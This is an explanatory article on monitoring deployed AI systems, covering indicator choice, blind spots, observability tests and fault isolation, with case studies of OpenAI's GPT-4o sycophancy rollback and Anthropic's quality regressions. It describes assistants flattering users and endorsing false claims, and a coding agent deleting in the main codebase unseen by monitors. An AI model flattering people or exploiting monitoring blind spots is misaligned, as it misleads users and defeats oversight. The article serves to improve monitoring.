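# Choosing What to Measure When Monitoring an AI System, and the Changes That Go Unmeasured

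## What monitoring an AI system involves, and why not everything is measured

Monitoring an AI system means repeatedly measuring how it behaves while people use it and comparing the results with what its operators expect. It complements the tests that developers run before release, which take place in a controlled setting with inputs the testers chose. After release, people ask questions that nobody anticipated, and a language model may answer the same question differently on two occasions. Engineers monitored ordinary software long before modern AI, mainly by tracking whether a program was running, how fast it responded and how often it returned an error. An AI system can do well on all three measures and still do its job badly, for example by replying within a second with a fluent but wrong answer.

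So operators have to track other things, and there are far more candidates than anyone can measure. Whatever they leave out can change without their noticing.

### The control loop

A household thermostat is a simple example of a control loop, a cycle of measuring a quantity, comparing it with a target and acting on the difference. Someone sets a target of 20 °C. A sensor measures the room's temperature, and a controller compares the reading with the target. If the reading is too low, the controller switches on the furnace, which warms the room and changes the next reading. An open door, a cold night and a houseful of guests, disturbances of the kind listed in a University of Illinois control lecture, all affect the temperature, so the thermostat adjusts for them without measuring them directly. But if the furnace leaks carbon monoxide, the air can become dangerous while the room stays at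 exactly 20 °C, and the thermostat will not react because it measures only temperature.

For example, an online shop might use a chat assistant to answer customers' questions about orders and refunds. Every day, the shop's engineers record the response time, the share of requests that fail, the share of conversations that customers rate as helpful, and the share of replies that an automatic filter flags as offensive. They compare each figure with a baseline, such as its average over the month before the last update. The shop then installs a new version, and the helpful ratings drop from 80 to 65 per cent. The engineers might roll back to the old version or retrain the model on better examples. Or they might read some of the conversations, find that a courier strike has upset customers, and leave the assistant unchanged.

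Monitoring an AI system takes much more human work than running a thermostat. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 sources on the practice, 37 academic and 57 from "gray" literature, chiefly the websites of monitoring tools. It divides the work into defining what to monitor, observing, detecting, notifying, analysing and responding. Software now does most of the detecting and notifying, but people still mostly choose the metrics manually. The review found little guidance on how to turn an organisation's requirements into a working set of monitors.

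A *variable* is any quantity of the system, its users or its surroundings that can change, whether or not anyone measures it. For the shop's assistant, variables include the response time and the number of customers who leave the chat with a false belief about their guarantee. An *indicator* is a measured quantity that the engineers track and compare with a baseline or threshold, and the shop has four. To *instrument* a variable is to set up a measurement from which someone can read or infer its value. A *proxy* is an indicator that stands in for a property that is harder to measure. For example, the shop tracks helpful ratings as a proxy for whether the assistant solved the customer's problem. *Drift* is a change in a variable away from its baseline over time. It can be gradual, like a response time that rises slowly over a month, or come in steps, like a jump on the day of an update.

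Suppose the new version has also become more agreeable. A customer writes that surely the guarantee covers water damage, and the assistant says yes, which is false. Customers like to hear yes, so the ratings hold up or even improve, and the other three indicators stay where they were. How often the assistant endorses false claims has drifted, and no indicator tracks it, directly or by inference. That is *uninstrumented drift*. (The usual name for this particular fault is sycophancy, and OpenAI had to explain a real case of it, in its GPT-4o model, in April 2025.)

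A variable also counts as instrumented if it can be inferred from other measurements. A thermostat has no sensor for open windows, but a furnace that runs all afternoon without warming the room suggests that one is open. If false assurances reliably led to disputed refunds and the shop tracked disputes, agreement would be instrumented even though the shop never measured it directly.

### The property and the signal

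Even with a thermostat, what we record differs from what we care about. Control Guru's *Components of a Control Loop* lists the temperature of the house and the signal from the temperature sensor as separate items. The two normally agree, but a lamp under the sensor will make the reading too high. With an AI system, such differences arise far more easily, because we often care whether an answer was right, and a log of questions and answers does not contain that information.

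To judge whether a model's output was right, operators need *ground truth*, the actual outcome, which often arrives late or never. They therefore rely on what they can record at once, commonly *prediction drift*, a shift in the overall pattern of the model's outputs. Naveed and colleagues point out that operators can detect this shift without ground truth, but that it does not by itself show that performance fell.

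The share of customers who are promised a refund does not reliably show whether the refund assistant's answers are correct. In January, many people want to return gifts, and the share rises from 40 to 60 per cent, though every answer may be correct. On 1 March, the shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, and nobody updates the assistant. Customers ask the same questions and get the same answers as before, so the share stays at its usual 40 per cent, but many of the promises are now false.

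A little notation shows why no cleverer statistic would help in March. Write x for a question, f(x) for the assistant's answer and y for the correct answer. Then

error rate = Σₓ P(x) · P(y ≠ f(x) | x)

The pattern of questions is P(x), and the pattern of answers depends only on P(x) and f. The new refund rule changed neither P(x) nor f. It changed which answer is correct for a given question, which affects only the second factor. Any statistic computed from questions and answers alone will therefore look the same before and after the rule change, at least until customers find out and their complaints change the pattern of questions.

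*Data drift* is a change in a system's inputs, while *concept drift* is a change in how those inputs relate to correct outcomes. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), an earlier review by an overlapping team, notes that practitioners use shifts in inputs and predictions as proxies for performance because ground truth is so often missing. In the 2026 review, these shifts are among the properties that sources monitor most, and only two of the 94 sources monitor concept drift. That count probably overstates the gap, since teams that can compare predictions with outcomes will see the damage when they measure predictive performance, though teams without outcome data cannot do this.

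Teams that monitor chat assistants often use a second language model to grade the replies. The grader can assess what a reply means, which counting refunds doesn't do. But its grade is still a proxy for the judgment of a user or an expert. If the grader relies on an outdated refund policy, it will approve replies that promise refunds the company no longer offers.

### What practitioners find unsettled

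*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest account of what people in the field find hard. It draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One workshop had 33 federal staff, another had 26 outside experts, and the third had 157 attendees. The report, published in March as NIST AI 800-4, sorts monitoring into six categories that overlap somewhat. The examples in the right-hand column apply them to the shop.

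| Category | What it asks | A possible indicator for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of refund answers that match the current policy |
| Operational | Is the service steady across its infrastructure? | Response time, failed requests |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Helpful ratings |
| Security | Is it open to attack or misuse? | Attempts to extract another customer's data |
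| Compliance | Does it follow laws, standards and policies? | Replies that omit a notice the law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Money that customers lose by acting on wrong answers |

The shop's four indicators cover operations well but don't cover large-scale impacts. A table like this can show where indicators are missing but can't supply them, as the workshop attendees acknowledged. One said it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Others asked whether to set the scope by level of risk or tailor it to each use, and when an AI feature inside an ordinary product is too minor to monitor. The literature raised the question of whether the traditional metrics for performance and safety suffice or the field needs new ones. Attendees also wanted baselines, and thresholds for how large a deviation should trigger a review.

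The uncertainty varies from row to row. For functionality, Rao and colleagues found more interest in how to monitor than in what to monitor; for compliance, they found the reverse. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, which they read as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject. Participants asked how to monitor sycophancy and how to document the ways users change their own behaviour, which is where the shop's agreeable assistant went unnoticed.

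This evidence has limits. The organisers worked from notes, not recordings, and the list of difficulties does not show how many attendees raised each one. It describes practice in mid-2025. The counts in Naveed and colleagues are consistent with it, though. In their review, 19 sources report trouble deciding between competing monitoring aims, such as wider coverage and lower cost, and nine offer something that helps. Nine report a lack of accepted standards, and only two offer any remedy.

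### Why the set stays small

Cost is the obvious reason not to measure everything. Monitoring requires paying for computing, storage and, above all, people, and the workshop attendees singled out long tasks by AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) as a particular strain. Cost has also received more engineering work than any other obstacle. Eight sources in the 2026 review report it and 14 address it, for instance by using cheaper grading models or checking only a sample of the traffic.

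Sampling can miss rare faults. If the shop handles 100,000 conversations a day and reviewers read 1,000 of them, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations will affect about ten customers a day, but the day's sample has only a roughly 10 per cent chance of including even one case.

Privacy concerns rule out some measurements that would otherwise be easy to make. People tell chat assistants about their health and their marriages, and a log detailed enough to reveal a subtle harm may also identify the person. Tamkin and colleagues, whose Clio tool summarises how people use Anthropic's models, describe a trade-off between privacy and granularity. One workshop attendee wanted to know whether the users were children, doctors or people in elder care, since that changes what is at stake, but many operators would rather not record this information.

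The records are also kept in different places. The shop's assistant might look up an order in one system, call a model that another company hosts, and pass the reply through a filter from a third. The model's developer does not know how customers use it unless the shop shares that information, which contracts or privacy law may forbid. Naveed and colleagues distinguish five layers of a system: data preparation, the model, the agent software around it, the infrastructure, and the application with its business results. None of their 94 sources monitors all five, and eight monitor four. These counts somewhat overstate the gap, because only agents have an agent layer and a company may run several tools side by side. Still, a fault that begins in one layer and appears in another is hard to trace when different teams hold the two logs.

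Missing ground truth is a different kind of limit on what can be measured, because more money or better logging may not supply it. Corrective action can even remove it, since if a human colleague steps in before the assistant answers, nobody learns whether the answer would have been right. Asking users is a weak substitute. One attendee said that people ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when they are unhappy. Fifteen sources in the 2026 review report the problem, and the eight that address it mostly use more proxies.

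Finally, few people have a reason to pay for more monitoring. Attendees told Rao and colleagues that customers have to be persuaded to buy monitoring as an extra feature, that developers have little obligation to consider harm to the people affected, and that firms have few incentives to report incidents. An operator that starts measuring a new variable may well discover a problem that it would then have to fix or disclose.

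These obstacles affect some variables more than others. Response time is very easy to record, contains nothing personal, needs no expert to confirm it and annoys paying customers when it gets worse. The rate at which an assistant talks people out of refunds they are due has none of those advantages. Unless teams choose indicators deliberately, they will probably end up monitoring whatever is easy to record. Workshop attendees called this the streetlight effect, after the habit of searching where the light is good. The 2026 review partly fits this pattern, since operational performance is among the most frequently monitored properties and effects on users and the business get less attention. But safety also ranks near the top, and harmful text is not trivial to detect, so ease of measurement cannot be the whole explanation.

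There are four main views on how to choose better measures. The first is to list hazards and ask, for each, which measurement would change if it occurred. The second is to track broad statistics of the system's behaviour and investigate any departure from normal, accepting some false alarms. The third is to examine the model's internal states and its chain of thought, which is the text it writes as its reasoning before it answers or acts. The fourth is that the measures have to keep changing, because a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people or training processes optimize for it (Goodhart's law).

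## Why the choice of indicators limits what can be detected

On all four views, no analysis of readings can distinguish two situations that produce the same readings. For example, the shop's four indicators can read the same in a week when its assistant answers questions about the guarantee correctly and in a week when it tells customers whatever they hope to hear. Any alarm, chart or report that the engineers compute from those indicators will then be identical for both weeks. A *blind spot* is a set of different situations that produce the same readings on every indicator.

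### Blind spots

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, sets this idea out formally. The paper, a single-author preprint from October, mainly concerns what tests can establish about a model's abilities, but its first result applies to any monitor. Take every situation that a monitor might encounter, and put two situations in the same group if the monitor gives the same reading for both. Every situation falls into exactly one group, so the groups form what mathematicians call a partition. Write P(s) for the reading in situation s, and g for the rule that turns a reading into a verdict. The verdict is then g(P(s)), and

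if P(s) = P(t), then g(P(s)) = g(P(t)).

This proof applies to any g that uses only the readings, whether it is a simple threshold, a neural network or a panel of experts. Better analysis therefore cannot distinguish situations that produce the same readings.

Mahran's worked example is a judge that grades solutions to maths problems. The reasoning in a solution is either valid or flawed, and the final answer is a digit from 0 to 9, which makes 20 kinds of solution. The judge's rubric covers only the final answer, so it sorts the 20 kinds into ten groups, each containing a valid and a flawed solution with the same answer. A longer rubric that still covers only the answer can't distinguish more than ten groups. A second judge that checks only whether the reasoning is valid forms just two groups on its own, but together the two judges distinguish all 20 kinds. A third judge that reports whether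 the answer is odd or even would add nothing, because the answer already determines that.

Adding a monitor lets a set of monitors distinguish more situations if and only if the new monitor can distinguish at least two situations that none of the existing ones can tell apart. A second measure of response time, however precise, would therefore not help the shop detect false assurances.

Someone who has only the readings also can't detect a blind spot, because two situations that produce the same readings look like one. The engineers could study their four indicators for years and still need something else, such as a customer's lawsuit or a fifth measurement, to learn about the false assurances. The same was true in March, when the refund rule changed but the pattern of questions stayed the same.

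Mahran assumes that readings have no noise, so two situations either give the same reading or do not, and leaves open how far the results extend to noisy readings. In practice many blind spots are partial, meaning that an indicator does differ between the two situations, but by little compared with the noise. Suppose false assurances lower the weekly helpful rating by 0.1 percentage points, while the rating varies by 3 points from week to week for other reasons. The engineers would have to average about 900 weeks of ratings before the random error shrank to the size of the effect.

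### The observability test

A single reading may be the same in two situations that a series of readings would tell apart. Control engineers have studied this possibility since the 1960s, when Rudolf Kalman introduced observability. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (Liu and Barabási, 2016) reviews the theory. The *state* of a system is the list of variables that describe it at one moment. The system is *observable* if someone who knows how it works can recover the whole state from the measured inputs and outputs over time.

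For a linear system there is an exact test. Let x(t) be the state in week t, a list of N variables. A matrix A gives next week's state from this week's, and a matrix C picks out what the sensors measure:

x(t+1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t)

The first reading is C x(0), the second is CA x(0), the third is CA² x(0), and so on. The system is observable if and only if the matrices C, CA, CA², up to CAᴺ⁻¹, stacked on top of each other, have rank N. This means that the stack has N independent rows, none of which is a combination of the others. Each independent row supplies a new equation for the unknown state, and solving for its N unknowns takes N equations. Readings beyond the Nth add no new equations, since Aᴺ is a combination of the lower powers of A.

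Here is a model of the shop's assistant with only two variables. Let q be its rated quality and r its level of flattery, meaning how readily it agrees with false claims. Both are deviations from a baseline of zero. The shop measures only q, so C = [1, 0]. Suppose first that

A = [[0.9, 0], [0, 1]].

The top row says that 90 per cent of any deviation in quality carries over to the next week. The bottom row says that flattery stays where it is. Neither affects the other. Multiplying out gives CA = [0.9, 0], so the stack is

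[1, 0]

[0.9, 0].

The second row is 0.9 times the first, so the rank is 1 and the system is not observable. The readings will be q, 0.9q, 0.81q and so on, whatever the value of r. All states with the same q but different r form one blind spot.

Now suppose small random shocks hit both variables every week, say from updates and changes in the mix of customers, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The shocks to flattery accumulate, and because the variances of independent shocks add, the variance of r after 100 weeks is 100 × 0.1² = 1. Its standard deviation is therefore 1.0, ten times that of a single weekly shock. Quality receives shocks of the same size, but a tenth of each deviation fades every week, so its standard deviation levels off at about 0.23. The engineers see a stable chart of ratings for two years while flattery wanders far from where it began. Training that rewards high ratings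 could be worse than random shocks because it could push flattery steadily in one direction, a danger central to the fourth view.

Change one number, so that each unit of flattery adds 0.2 to the next week's rated quality:

A = [[0.9, 0.2], [0, 1]].

Now CA = [0.9, 0.2], which is not a multiple of [1, 0]. The rank is 2, and the engineers can work out flattery without a sensor for it, from

r(t) = (q(t+1) − 0.9 q(t)) / 0.2.

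If quality is 1.0 this week and 1.1 next week, only 0.9 of next week's figure carries over from this week. The other 0.2 must come from flattery, so r = 1.0.

The weekly shocks make this estimate rough. A shock of 0.1 to quality produces an error of 0.5 in the estimate of flattery from one pair of weeks. If the engineers combine many weeks with the best weights, they can keep the typical error in their estimate of current flattery to about 0.24. If the effect of flattery on ratings were 0.02 instead of 0.2, the rank would still be 2, but the typical error would settle at about 0.7. The test gives only a yes or a no, so an operator also needs to know how precise the estimate will be and how soon it will arrive.

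*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) gives a numerical example of how much the timing of readings can matter. Nagaraj and Lee, Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, describe the work as preliminary and its numbers as illustrative. In the example, a trading agent is drifting towards its borrowing limit and will reach it in 20 seconds. With a reading every 0.1 seconds, the paper's formula gives an average detection delay of 3.5 seconds. With equally accurate readings every 30 seconds, the average delay is about 17 minutes. The variable is observable in both cases, but only the faster schedule leaves time to act.

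### When nobody knows the model

The engineers could calculate r correctly because they knew A. Suppose they use 0.9 for the carry-over of quality when the true figure is 0.95. Without any flattery, quality is 2.0 one week and 1.9 the next. Their formula gives (1.9 − 1.8) / 0.2 = 0.5, so they wrongly infer substantial flattery. They would make the same mistake if a faster courier pleased customers.

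Liu and Barabási write that the theory requires an accurate map of which components influence which, a description of the form those influences take, and the values of the parameters. They say that at least one of these is missing for most complex systems. For example, biologists' maps covered less than 20 per cent of the potential interactions between proteins in human cells.

An AI operator usually lacks all three. A developer has every weight of a language model, but the weights do not show how flattery affects ratings or how customers' trust changes over a year. These relationships also depend on the customers, and an update to the assistant may suddenly change them.

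Real systems are rarely linear either, and this can create more blind spots. Liu and Barabási give a system of four variables in which the one measured variable responds only to the product of two hidden ones. If one hidden variable is doubled and the other halved, every later reading is the same as it would have been without the change. Complaints to the shop could behave the same way, because their number is the number of wrong answers multiplied by the share of affected customers who complain. Two hundred complaints might mean 2,000 wrong answers with 10 per cent of customers complaining, or 4,000 wrong answers with 5 per cent complaining. If customers come to trust the assistant more as it gets worse, and so complain less, the count may not change.

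We can still learn something without knowing the numbers. Ramos, Aguiar and Pequito (2020), in *Structural Systems Theory*, survey methods that need only the pattern of influences, meaning which entries of the matrices are zero. Some patterns make observability impossible whatever values the nonzero entries take. With any other pattern, almost every choice of those values gives an observable system, provided the values are independent of each other. In the shop's model, replacing 0.2 with any other nonzero number still gives rank 2.

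An operator could therefore check the indicators on paper by drawing an arrow for every influence of one variable on another, then looking for a chain of arrows from each variable of concern to some indicator. If no chain leads from flattery to anything the shop measures, no statistical method will recover flattery from those measurements. Finding a chain is weaker evidence, because the approach is only qualitative, as Ramos and colleagues acknowledge, and treats an effect of 0.02 like an effect of 0.2. The drawing also contains only the variables and arrows that somebody thought of.

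Observability has also been used to study language models directly. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (2024) treats a model as a dynamical system whose output is its text. It concludes that models are generally observable without a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, which a user normally doesn't see) but not with one. Experiments on GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, which are small models by today's standards, confirmed that different sequences of internal states can produce the same text. What a user can infer about a model's internal state is a different matter from what weekly ratings reveal about flattery, but the result does mean that even a complete transcript can fail to show which internal states produced it.

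### Estimating only what matters

Few operators need to recover the whole state. Montanari, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks*, study the weaker requirement that the readings determine a chosen set of target variables. Call the observability stack O, and let F be a matrix whose rows pick out the targets. The system is *functionally observable* if and only if

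rank of O with F added underneath = rank of O.

In words, adding the targets must not add an independent row. If it does, the target contains something that the readings do not determine.

To see the difference, add a third variable to the shop's second model, the number of exclamation marks the assistant uses. It persists from week to week, and it neither affects nor depends on the other two. The stack now has three rows:

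[1, 0, 0]

[0.9, 0.2, 0]

[0.81, 0.38, 0].

The observability matrix has rank 2, so this system of three variables is not observable. Adding the row [0, 1, 0] for flattery leaves the rank at 2, so the shop can still estimate flattery. Adding [0, 0, 1] for exclamation marks raises the rank to 3, so the shop cannot estimate those, but they probably don't matter to it.

Montanari and colleagues illustrate this with a network of ten variables and two sensors. The rank is 9, because one variable has no path to a sensor, yet they can estimate their target by tracking only two variables. In a slightly different network, they could still estimate the target after removing one of the two sensors, but the estimator had to track seven variables instead of two. An operator can therefore sometimes make do with fewer measurements by modelling more of the system. The team used the method to detect false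 data in power grids and to estimate infection rates in areas with little testing, and in both cases it already had equations for the system.

The operator must also specify F before running the test. The test does not cover any harm left out of F, so a system can pass while that harm grows. Functional observability makes the measurement problem smaller, but the operator still has to choose what matters. The first view's hazard lists are one way to make that choice.

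### Detecting a fault and identifying it

Readings may show that something is wrong without showing what. Engineers call a fault *detectable* if it changes at least one indicator in a way normal operation does not, and *isolable* from another fault if the readings also distinguish the two.

Cheng, D'Arpino and Rizzoni (2020), in *Optimal Sensor Placement in Lithium-Ion Battery Pack for Fault Detection and Isolation*, work through the case of a single battery cell with a current sensor and a voltage sensor. From the current, an engineer can calculate how much charge the cell has left and so what its voltage should be. The difference between this figure and the voltage sensor's reading is called the *residual*. It is zero when everything works. When a sensor fails, Cheng and colleagues give it as

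residual = voltage sensor's error + R × current sensor's error,

where R is the cell's internal resistance. Take R = 0.05 ohms. If the voltage sensor reads 0.1 volts too high, the residual is 0.1. If the current sensor reads 2 amperes too high, the residual is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 as well. The engineer knows that a sensor has probably failed but not which one to replace.

Cheng and colleagues then ask what each extra sensor would add. They consider short circuits inside and outside the cell, as well as sensor faults. A load current sensor measures the current that reaches the device the battery powers.

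| Sensors | Faults they detect | Detected faults they tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor | None | None |
| Cell current, voltage | All except an external short circuit | None |
| Load current, voltage | All | None |
| Cell current, voltage, temperature | All except an external short circuit | All |
| Cell current, voltage, load current | All | All except an external short circuit and a fault in the load-current sensor |
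| Cell current, voltage, two for load current | All | All |

A single sensor detects nothing because there is no second reading to compare with its own. More surprisingly, two well-chosen sensors detect an external short circuit that three others miss (third and fourth rows). The temperature sensor adds a reading, but an external short circuit would not make that reading inconsistent with the other two.

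These results depend on exact equations and ignore noise. They also ignore how a fault develops over time, which can sometimes help identify its source. For instance, a steady error in the current sensor would gradually corrupt the estimate of remaining charge, so an engineer who watched the residual long enough might identify that sensor after all.

The shop could face the same ambiguity if it added a second language model to grade replies. If customers' ratings fell while the grader's scores stayed high, the grader might be using last year's refund policy, or customers might be angry about the courier strike. The engineers would know to look further because the two indicators disagree, but each explanation calls for a different remedy. An employee who compared 200 replies with the current policy would provide a third measurement to distinguish the two explanations.

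### How feedback hides a fault

A control loop can remove the evidence of a fault from the quantity it controls. Suppose it is 0 °C outside and a house needs 1 kilowatt of heating to stay at 20 °C. Someone leaves a window open, which doubles the rate at which the house loses heat. If the heating were fixed at 1 kilowatt, the temperature would fall to 10 °C and the occupants would notice. With a thermostat, the heating rises to 2 kilowatts and the room stays at 20 °C, so the fault is visible in the heating power but not in the temperature.

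The temperature will eventually show the problem if the heat loss grows large enough. If the furnace can deliver at most 3 kilowatts, the room stays at 20 °C until the heat loss has tripled. Beyond that point the room begins to cool, because the furnace is already at full power and the loop can't compensate any further.

*Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) states that feedback weakens the effect of a fault and so makes it harder to detect. In its tests on a helicopter model with an automatic controller, the detectors still caught all three faults. They had access to the controller's commands as well as the sensors' readings.

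Where the effort is measured also matters. Suppose no window is open, but the furnace has aged and delivers only 70 per cent of the heat the thermostat commands. The thermostat raises its command to about 1.43 kilowatts, and the furnace delivers the usual 1 kilowatt. The temperature and the delivered heat are both normal, and only the command has changed. *Energy-Based Fault Detection and Isolation Framework for Flat Port-Hamiltonian Mechanical Systems* (2026) uses the commanded effort of a machine's controller because a measurement of the delivered effort already includes the loss.

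Nagaraj and Lee apply the idea to AI agents. If a safety mechanism blocks an agent's harmful actions, monitoring only the results will reveal few problems. They propose recording what the agent attempts before the mechanism intervenes, such as the orders it drafts and the edits it proposes. In their model, the strength of this signal does not depend on how much the mechanism blocks.

Suppose the shop's engineers try to improve the assistant by having it rewrite any reply that the filter flags and send the reply only once it passes. The share of sent replies that the filter flags will then always be zero, whatever the assistant writes in its first drafts. If the share of drafts that need rewriting rises from 1 to 5 per cent, only a count of rewrites will show it.

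A record of attempts can also miss changes. Nagaraj and Lee describe a coding agent whose monitors all count destructive operations, such as deletions, without recording what the agent deletes. When the agent starts making the same number of deletions in the main version of the software instead of a scratch copy, the count does not change, and more counters would not help. In their analysis, some harmful changes show up immediately in the attempts, while others show up only later in the results, where a control loop may suppress them. No number of monitors can detect changes that affect neither. The condition for this last case uses the same matrix products as Kalman's test and also assumes a linear system.

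### Several monitors with the same blind spot

Operators often add monitors to catch what others miss, but how much this helps depends on whether the monitors miss the same cases. Suppose two monitors each miss 20 per cent of harmful replies. If their misses are independent, together they miss 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). If they miss exactly the same replies, together they still miss 20 per cent, and the second monitor adds nothing. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, together they miss 12 per cent. The pair's miss rate therefore can't be calculated from the individual miss rates alone.

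More monitors do not remove the problem. Nagaraj and Lee consider N monitors that measure the same quantity, each with error variance σ², where any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / N).

When monitors' errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging ten monitors reduces the variance to 37 per cent of a single monitor's, and averaging a hundred reduces it to about 31 per cent. It never falls below 30 per cent. One example is a group of five monitors that all read the same log of an agent's actions, so that one false log misleads all five. Correlated errors of this kind slow detection, but a variable that affects no reading can never be detected.

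Mahran draws a similar conclusion about language models that grade other models' answers. Asking the same judge repeatedly adds no new distinctions, and asking judges that draw similar distinctions adds few. The theory leaves out noise, so it slightly understates the value of repetition. If a grader makes random errors on 20 per cent of replies, a majority vote over five independent attempts cuts the error rate to about 6 per cent. But if the grader has an outdated refund policy, all five attempts will approve the same false promise.

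Using graders from different companies may not be enough either. Mahran cites Goel and colleagues (2025), who found that a grader gives a model higher scores when the model's mistakes resemble the grader's own. For refunds, the shop might do better to compare what the assistant promised with what the accounts department paid. Payment records also contain errors, but those errors have little to do with how a language model reads a refund policy.

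## Cases in which the measured quantities looked good and something else got worse

The shop and its assistant are invented, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of real updates that passed their checks and then made a product worse. These accounts are useful because they list what each company was measuring at the time, though outsiders can check only parts of them.

### GPT-4o and flattery, April 2025

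OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested updates to GPT-4o, a model it offered in its chatbot, ChatGPT. Staff scored each candidate update on *offline evaluations*, prepared sets of questions and tasks on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. Experienced model designers chatted with it, a step the company calls a "vibe check". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but mostly covered harm by malicious users. Finally, OpenAI ran an *A/B test*, in which a small number of users got the new version while the company tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use.

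The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, so OpenAI was now training the model partly on user approval, a form of the optimisation pressure that the fourth view is about. The combined model did well on the offline evaluations, and users in the A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. No evaluation in the launch process tracked sycophancy either, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while and researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI launched the update, relying on the evaluation and A/B results over the testers' impressions.

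The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions widespread reports that the model supported delusions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday 28 April began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

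OpenAI's account of the cause is tentative. A week after the launch, the company wrote only that each change "may have played a part". The explanation of why the checks failed is more certain, because it doesn't depend on which change was responsible. The A/B test measured whether people liked the replies, and people can like replies that are bad for them. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company also wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone who gives a thumbs-up seconds after reading a reply doesn't yet know how acting on the advice will turn out.

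Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. It also committed to blocking launches when qualitative signals indicate behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if A/B tests look good.

OpenAI now says that launching was the wrong decision. But the weight the testers' impressions deserved at the time depends on how often testers find a model slightly off and it turns out to be fine, and the company doesn't give that figure. If testers have doubts about half of all updates, and most of those updates cause no trouble, a vague doubt is weak evidence of a problem.

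### Infrastructure bugs, August and September 2025

OpenAI had no measure of sycophancy at launch. Anthropic did measure the quality of its models' answers, but still took weeks to find out why the answers were getting worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces the problem to three bugs in the systems that run its Claude models.

On 5 August, a routing error began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs, which gave worse answers. At first the error affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers increased the share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. The share was much lower on other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18 per cent on Amazon's Bedrock and staying below 0.0004 per cent on Google's Vertex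 AI.

On 25 August, a misconfiguration began to corrupt some output. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the answer, or an obvious syntax error in code. The problem lasted until 28 August for two Opus models and until 2 September for Sonnet 4.

A compiler bug appeared at about the same time and sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration. Engineers had seen a similar fault in December 2024 and written a workaround. In August they believed they had fixed the root cause, so they removed the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper bug. That bug was hard to study because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models, but does not say what share of traffic it or the corrupted output affected.

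Users began to complain in early August. At first Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. It deployed a fix for the routing error on 4 September, 30 days after the error began, and took two more weeks to roll it out everywhere.

Anthropic's benchmarks had not shown the decline that users described. One reason, according to the company, is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, a model that writes a faulty line of code may see the error message and correct the line. A test that checks only the finished program will then give the same score as before.

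Noise was another reason the problem was hard to detect. Suppose, for illustration, that a misrouted request fails 20 percentage points more often than a normal one. If 0.8 per cent of requests are misrouted, the overall success rate falls by 0.16 points. A test of 1,000 questions with a success rate of about 80 per cent has a standard error of about 1.3 points, eight times the size of the drop. Even if 16 per cent of requests were misrouted, the success rate would fall by only 3.2 points.

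Individual users could fare much worse than these averages suggest. About 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same server. As a result, some people repeatedly got poor answers while others noticed nothing, and their reports contradicted each other.

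Privacy rules slowed the investigation further. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't read the ones they needed for reproducing a bug. The company has since developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one. It also added a test for unexpected characters and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

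### Changes to Claude Code, March and April 2026

Half a year later, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again identifies three causes, this time deliberate changes to the product.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much less delay on most tasks, and the company accepted that tradeoff. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible so that users could raise it, but most people kept the default, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.

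On 26 March, Anthropic changed how the program handles old sessions. If a user returned after more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn of the session. Claude kept working but increasingly lost the record of why it had chosen its approach, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder for staff to reproduce. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

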